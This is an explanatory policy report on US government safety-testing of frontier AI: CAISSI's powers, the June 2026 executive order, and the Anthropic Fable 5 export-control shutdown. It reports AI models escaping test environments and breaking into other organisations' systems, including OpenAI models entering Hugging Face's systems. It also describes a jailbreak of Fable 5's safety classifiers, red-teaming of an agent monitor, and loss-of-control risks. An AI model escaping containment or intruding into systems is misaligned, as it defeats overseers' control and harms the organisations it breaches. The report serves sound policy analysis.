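# Could the United States build a government body to safety-test frontier AI, and does the race to AGI make it impractical?

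## What would a government testing body for frontier AI do?

A government testing body for frontier AI examines the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Depending on its legal powers, it might only tell a company what it found, or it might keep a model off the market until the company has dealt with the problem. The United States already has a small office of the first kind, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, and it tests American companies' models when those companies agree. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the country could build a stronger body, or whether doing so would be practical while its companies compete with China and with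 one another.

### Frontier models and AGI

The "frontier" is the leading edge of what AI can do at a given time, so the set of frontier models changes with every major release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on very broad data and can do many different jobs, from drafting a contract to writing software. The definition says "could" because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do. The paper suggests the amount of computing power used in training as a first rough marker, but acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a regulation. The definition also excludes narrow systems, even hazardous ones, such as a drug-discovery program that generated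 over 40,000 candidate poisons when researchers had it search for toxic molecules.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much looser term. It roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording caused trouble once money depended on it, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI reached AGI. The two companies therefore needed a test, and they reportedly settled on systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they assigned an independent expert panel to verify AGI, and in April 2026 they apparently dropped the clause.

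*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the thinking skills of a well-educated adult as its standard, splits them into ten equally weighted abilities, and measures these with tests adapted from the ones psychologists use on people. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model and now more than a year old, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the leading developers each use a working definition that suits their own plans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario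 Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will come is about what the word means.

So a "race to AGI" has no agreed finish line, and a law that applied only once a company had reached AGI would invite arguments about whether it had, which Microsoft and OpenAI had to address in their contracts. A testing body can avoid most of these arguments by testing whether a model can do specific dangerous things, regardless of what anyone calls the model.

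Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but when a federal document mentions "Super Intelligence" (SI), it usually means AI in general. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to the executive branch and defines SI by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it includes even a program that recommends films.

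### What an evaluation looks like, and what it looks for

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose the testers want to know whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw. They set up an isolated computer (a sandbox) and install a program with a security flaw that they don't disclose to the model. They put a random string of characters in a file that can be reached only by exploiting the flaw. Then they give the model a command line and a short instruction to retrieve the string.

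From there the model works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the output and issuing the next command. It might read the program's source code, find that the program never checks the length of some input, and write a few lines of code that take control of the machine by sending an overlong input. The model passes if it returns the right string, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. The testers repeat the run many times because the same model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. They also work up from easy flaws to ones that would keep a professional busy for days.

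A success is strong evidence, provided the model did not reach the string by some shortcut. A failure is harder to interpret, because better tools or more time might have changed the result. AGI Society reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Testers also have to decide whether to measure the model's abilities or its safeguards. A model that refuses to attack the program may still be able to do so. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that some outside evaluators have therefore worked with versions that lack the usual refusals.

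Cyberattack is the easiest of the major harms to test for, because the model can carry out the whole attack in a sandbox. For biological and chemical weapons, the worry Anderljung and colleagues describe is a model that allows a non-expert to design and make one. No tester will let anyone carry out that whole process, so testers instead put expert questions to the model or measure "uplift", which is how much further people get on a harmless stand-in task with the model's help than without it. These methods are still being developed, and NIST is accepting public comments on a draft guide to uplift evaluations until 22 February 2027.

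The third harm is loss of human control, on which officials have committed themselves least. It covers a model that deceives its operators, gets around their restrictions or keeps acting after they want it to stop. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues called this possible but said it was unclear whether models would develop that way. In 2026 OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Charnock and colleagues treat the episode as the clearest of several recent containment failures. Yet the center's mission statement, on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording could include loss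 of control, but the page never mentions it.

### The powers, from weakest to strongest

A testing body's effect depends heavily on whether it can act on its results. The weakest arrangement is voluntary access. In August 2024 the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. These set up a framework for it to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and it planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Such agreements give government specialists early access to models without a new law, but a company that dislikes the terms can decline to sign.

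If submission is compulsory, developers can't choose whether to be tested, so reluctant ones face the same scrutiny as willing ones. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to securities law, which requires companies to file financial information every quarter. The law can also set the terms of testing, including how many weeks testers get and whether they see a version of the model without safeguards. But compulsory submission alone does not require the company to act on anything the testers find.

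Publishing the results brings in outside pressure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets the example by running cars into walls with dummies inside and sharing the data with the public, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. Car buyers can use those results, and business customers and insurers could use the AI equivalent. Publication also lets outsiders criticize the testers' methods. Unlike crash test data, though, some AI results would be dangerous to publish in full, such as an account of how a model helped someone towards a pathogen. A body that relies on voluntary submissions can publish too, if its agreements allow it.

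A body with the power to demand fixes might require further training so that the model refuses certain requests, or closer monitoring of users. It would need fines or some other penalty to enforce its demands. Anderljung and colleagues think that in many cases a model should be released with added safeguards, rather than released without restrictions or withheld. Timing matters a great deal because a company can repair a model after release if it runs the model on its own servers, but it can't repair existing copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites.

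That is much of the case for a power to delay or block release, which can take two forms. Under a stop order, the company may release its model unless the regulator steps in, so the regulator has to find any problem and act before the launch date. Under an approval regime, the company may not release the model until the regulator agrees that it is safe enough. If the tests are inconclusive or the agency is short of staff, the model can still be released under a stop order but not under an approval regime. New drugs require approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI approval regime, notes that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman once told the Senate that the company supported risk assessments before release as part of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues were more guarded. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible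 large-scale harm and lesser measures looked inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

A body whose authority begins at release would miss whatever happens earlier. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and the company's staff use it internally, sometimes for months. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so a rule about public release would not have applied to it. The strongest powers therefore also cover training and the company's own use of its models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval in stages, the first before training and later ones before a company publishes a model's parameters or sells access to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes lighter requirements at first. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large planned training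 runs. As the risks grew, they would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe.

Internal use calls for something closer to inspection than testing. Charnock and colleagues propose "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. There have been two small trials. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Both companies let the evaluators in voluntarily. To do this work at unwilling companies, a government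 body would need something like the right of entry that federal inspectors have at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

### One office, three names

The center has only ever held the weakest of these powers, under two presidents with different ideas of its purpose. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023 at an international summit on AI safety in Britain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The center, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, was to carry out part of an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. Its work under the order was to develop standards for safety and testing, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for new risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) singled out the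 task of evaluating the most advanced models.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, although the institute's standards had been voluntary. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the evaluations, with a new emphasis on national security. Its added duties were to study foreign AI systems, including searching for hidden backdoors, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. FedScoop, which covers federal technology, judged that the word "safety" was gone but the main role was more or less the same.

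The third name, CAISSI, came in with the term "Super Intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using it by 12 October 2026, two weeks after Trump's order. The mission on NIST's site is the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still relies on voluntary agreements and includes no power to demand a model or hold back its release.

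### Two different questions

Anyone who wants to give this office real authority, or to replace it, has to answer two separate objections. The first is that an effective testing body cannot be built, because Congress will not pass the law, the agency will not find the staff, or the tests will not catch the danger in time. The second is that a country that restrains its own developers loses ground to rivals in the race to AGI without making the world safer.

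Either objection could be right while the other is wrong. Congress might create a competent agency whose reviews took so long that Chinese developers gained several months. Or the reviews might take two weeks and give China no advantage, yet miss what a model does when its developer runs it internally. Whether the tests work and whether the country has time to wait for the results are separate questions that need separate evidence.

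## What does the US government test now, and with what means?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under agreements with individual companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another voluntary review, for models that are unusually good at hacking, and put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge of it. In September six companies promised him that independent auditors would check their safety controls. All three arrangements are voluntary, and Congress gives CAISI only $10 million a year for its work.

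### The center's agreements with five companies

On 5 May 2026, the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the renegotiated agreements "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) normally records what the parties intend to do and does not bind them as a contract would. Meta, which also trains frontier models, was not among the five companies.

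Under the agreements, the center can test a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. By 5 May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that the companies had not yet released. That total appears to include tests done after release, so the center may have examined far fewer than 40 models before the public could use them. NIST does not break the total down by company, subject or length, so an evaluation could be a few days of checks or months of work.

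Developers "frequently" give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. The results show what someone could obtain by getting around the refusals, or by stealing the model and retraining it. But the companies decide when to supply these versions, and may not do so for every model.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret questions. Specialists from other agencies can join in, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer learns what the testers found and may improve the product, though it has no duty to.

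The public learns much less. The 2024 agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. And later in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer is a news outlet covering AI, and its main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.)

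### The June order, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Some administration officials had publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. As Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* observes, the order's text rules that out. Its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under the order. Congress could still create such a requirement, and the government's powers under other laws are unchanged.

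The review begins with a classified test. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to design the process: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through its civilian cyber-defense agency, CISA. They had to develop benchmarks for what models can do in cyber operations and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

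A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The access comes with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order cites rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that need help.

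In the final text of the order, the 30 days of government access end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) instead describes them as a month of access before publication, cut from 90 days in an earlier draft. If a company gave its model to the government on 1 March, to a group of banks and utilities on 31 March, and to everyone on 31 May, government testing would begin three months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gave the government the model for three days would also comply with the order.

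The partner stage makes sense because a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software could help the bank repair it before a thief uses the same skill to exploit it. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute the repairs. Most of the protection would therefore come from fixing other people's software before the model is widely available. The order has no provision for testers deciding that the model itself needs changing, or that a month is too short to tell.

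The order's threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that was outstanding at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall below it. The center's agreements are broader, since its mission includes biological and chemical weapons, but the order does not name the center. It mentions the Commerce Department only as one of the bodies to consult, through the director of NIST. However, Transformer reported hearing that the center would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards that followed.

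Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum on the government's own use of AI. It requires the national security agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. This requirement addresses the problem of losing control of a model more directly than any of the order's provisions on frontier models. But it covers only the systems those agencies adopt, so a company does not have to meet it to sell the same model to the public.

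BGR, a lobbying firm, called the order's voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), but expected some disagreement about the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side on policy, noted that the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the testers ran out of time. Collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would also give hackers a new target.

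The order also brought no new money, so agencies have to carry it out with what Congress has already given them. The Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Some of the work resembles tasks in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service sees the emphasis moving from safety, such as making models act on human values, towards security against threats like cyberattack.

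### An unpublished framework

According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that the framework was final. The official gave no details of its contents, but the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The text was still unpublished on 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The groups said they appreciated the administration's efforts on AI but objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier models.

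There is good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because developers could train their models on published questions, which would spoil the test, and detailed hacking exercises might help attackers. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. If it were published, outsiders would know how long reviews are supposed to take, what a company must hand over and whether anyone has to respond to a bad result. Banks and utilities could also plan for the early access that the order promises them. While both the tests and the rules are secret, a completed review gives the public very little reason for confidence in a model, even if the NSA did its work well.

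### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents. The administration responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

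The accord sets out four layers of checks at each company that trains and deploys frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how far it acts as its developers intend, during training and deployment. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not get into other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from those responsible for the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

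This goes further in some respects than the government's own testing, because the controls should already be running while a company trains its model. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, suggesting only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. ABC News reported that by early November the administration still had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises.

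Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have both signed the accord and made testing agreements with the center. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but neither was among the five companies with agreements in May.

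On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports. Its announced job is to bring together consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. This coordinating role is very different from examining models. The White House later told reporters that Trump had formally established the force and had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks.

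### Money and staff

The center's regular appropriation is $10 million a year. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. Half the loan plus the appropriation comes to about $15 million for 2026, the figure Transformer uses. The center can't count on a temporary loan to fund a permanent team, but bills before Congress would raise its regular funding.

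These sums are very small compared with those of the companies the center tests. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the end of September. That is three thousand times the center's annual appropriation. A testing office needs far less money than a developer because it doesn't have to train the models, but it does have to pay for computing time and for people who could earn far more at the companies. The five companies with agreements can all release new models within a few months of one another, so the center has to choose which ones to examine closely.

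The center has had a strong staff for its size. Transformer reported that many people consider its technical talent among the best in Washington. The article named the center's head of AI safety as Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. In November, ABC News described the center as "tiny" and said it had lost staff, without giving a number.

The closest comparison is Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models and, like the center, has no direct power to regulate the companies. ABC News puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's, while Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times the center's. The ratios probably differ because ABC News counts only the center's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer uses the $15 million total that includes the loan. On those totals, the institute's annual budget would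 be about $80 million by the first ratio and just under $90 million by the second.

The institute also has more than three times the center's staff. If its funding is almost six times as large, it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. The British advantage is therefore mainly in the number of staff, with some extra money per employee for computing and outside research.

That advantage seems to show in the results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, each company published a document describing the models' abilities and safety tests. Transformer reports that both documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This is suggestive but not a fair count of what each office found, because the companies decide what to include and some of the center's findings may be classified. Charlie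 Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what the British institute does, given that the companies are American.

The institute is also better connected within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency that helps defend British computer systems. An interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. A testing office without legal powers can therefore matter if officials who have such powers pay attention to its results. The American center would need more than a British-sized budget to have that influence. No statute sets out its duties, and, according to Transformer, neither federal officials nor the companies are legally required to listen to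 it.

### Who the center answers to

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. By early November the center still had only an acting director, who was also the head of NIST.

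In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The center had earlier published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but Transformer's account of the halt mentions no exception for foreign models. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, even though the center tests OpenAI's models. A company may want this because credible government tests can reassure its customers, and because a single expert office is easier to deal with than several agencies with different demands.

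In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The center remains part of the Commerce Department, so the arrangement affects whom its staff talk to and take direction from, and the administration could reverse it without any formal step.

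Critics fear that politics will influence findings on serious matters such as bioweapons, and that officials might soften or withhold results the tech industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in institutions with this much influence. Others think being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

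There is a good case for moving the center closer to the White House, because it had little influence from a distance. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The center seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but its results apparently had little effect. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials only after the first response. Staff who worked alongside the president's advisers might at least be able to show them test results before a decision.

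But the critics have firmer evidence than the optimists. Before the new arrangement began, the White House had removed one director and the administration had stopped the center's reports. Extra money was still only a possibility in November. The halt on publishing also makes the new arrangement harder to judge. If the center still released its assessments, outside researchers could compare them with their own tests of the same models and might notice if a serious finding had been left out.

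## Can the government already stop a model's release?

In practice, the government can. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about the company's two newest models, and that night Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide. The department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, before any court had ruled on them. Lawyers doubt that existing law gives the department this power, which matters for any plan to create a testing authority without a new statute.

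### Mythos and Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. That skill could help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

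Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still be far from anything dangerous. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

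### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. By wording requests in a certain way, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about the problem himself, even though Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic.

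Accounts of what happened next conflict. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to an article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence for any foreign national to access either model, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans as well. One user, Willison (2026), was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script first failed at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

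Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Kahn found many security experts who agreed that the bypass offered attackers nothing new. The government has published no evidence to the contrary. Officials may still have had reason to worry, because someone had got past the safeguards within three days of the launch and a worse bypass might have followed.

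### How the models came back

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations and to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

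Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the controls ended. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the filter leaves the model's abilities unchanged and does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. This was a modest fix if the original danger was as serious as Sacks suggested.

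The government's testing center had a clearer part in ending the shutdown than in starting it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order came from "our evaluation of the risks", not from a phone call. S&P Global reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the center's job. But according to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

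Both statements could be true if the center thought the safeguards were strong overall and officials acted on a single gap. In that case, the decision to shut down Fable 5 depended on a judgment about how much that gap mattered, and nobody has published the reasoning. The center reviewed the new safeguards before the controls ended.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

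OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The center tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the partners.

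The White House denied approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), pointing out that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But a week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described federal reviewers raising concerns for the company to resolve, according to Quartz (2026).

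OpenAI began discussing the release with officials before the Anthropic shutdown, so fear of a similar letter can't fully explain its cooperation. But it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight, which made a request from the same government hard to refuse. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the administration and now criticizes it, wrote that AI "is licensed now", under requirements that "change constantly and are always a secret".

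### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's order to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.

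The Anthropic letter cited a rule about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that officials had some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

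The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its own office, that legally counts as an export to China. The same reasoning probably applies to an Anthropic employee from abroad who works directly with a model's parameters, since anyone with the parameters and enough computing power can run the model.

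An ordinary user never receives the model's parameters. Anthropic's computers run the model and send back only the answer. This counts as a deemed export only if the company has "released" the technology to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating such access as a release "a considerable stretch". In 2016 the export-control bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

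The department's best reply relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can transfer much of the model's ability, access to it starts to resemble exporting the technology. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code.

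Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a different argument and considers the government's position at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build one might itself be controlled technology. This theory would target the dangerous material, but the department's letter named the models rather than particular kinds of answers, so it also blocked harmless uses such as help with a spreadsheet.

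In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access to controlled technology under export law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power now. The bill is only modest evidence of that, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to end a dispute over whether it already exists.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). A ruling might have settled the matter, but the company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

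Even if the government clearly won, export controls would be an awkward tool for safety testing. They restrict foreigners, so a developer that checked its customers' nationality could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. The regulations also exempt software that its maker has already published widely, so many open-weight models may be exempt. Rozenshtein warns that a ban on foreign employees can also remove the researchers a company needs to fix the model.

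### The Defense Production Act

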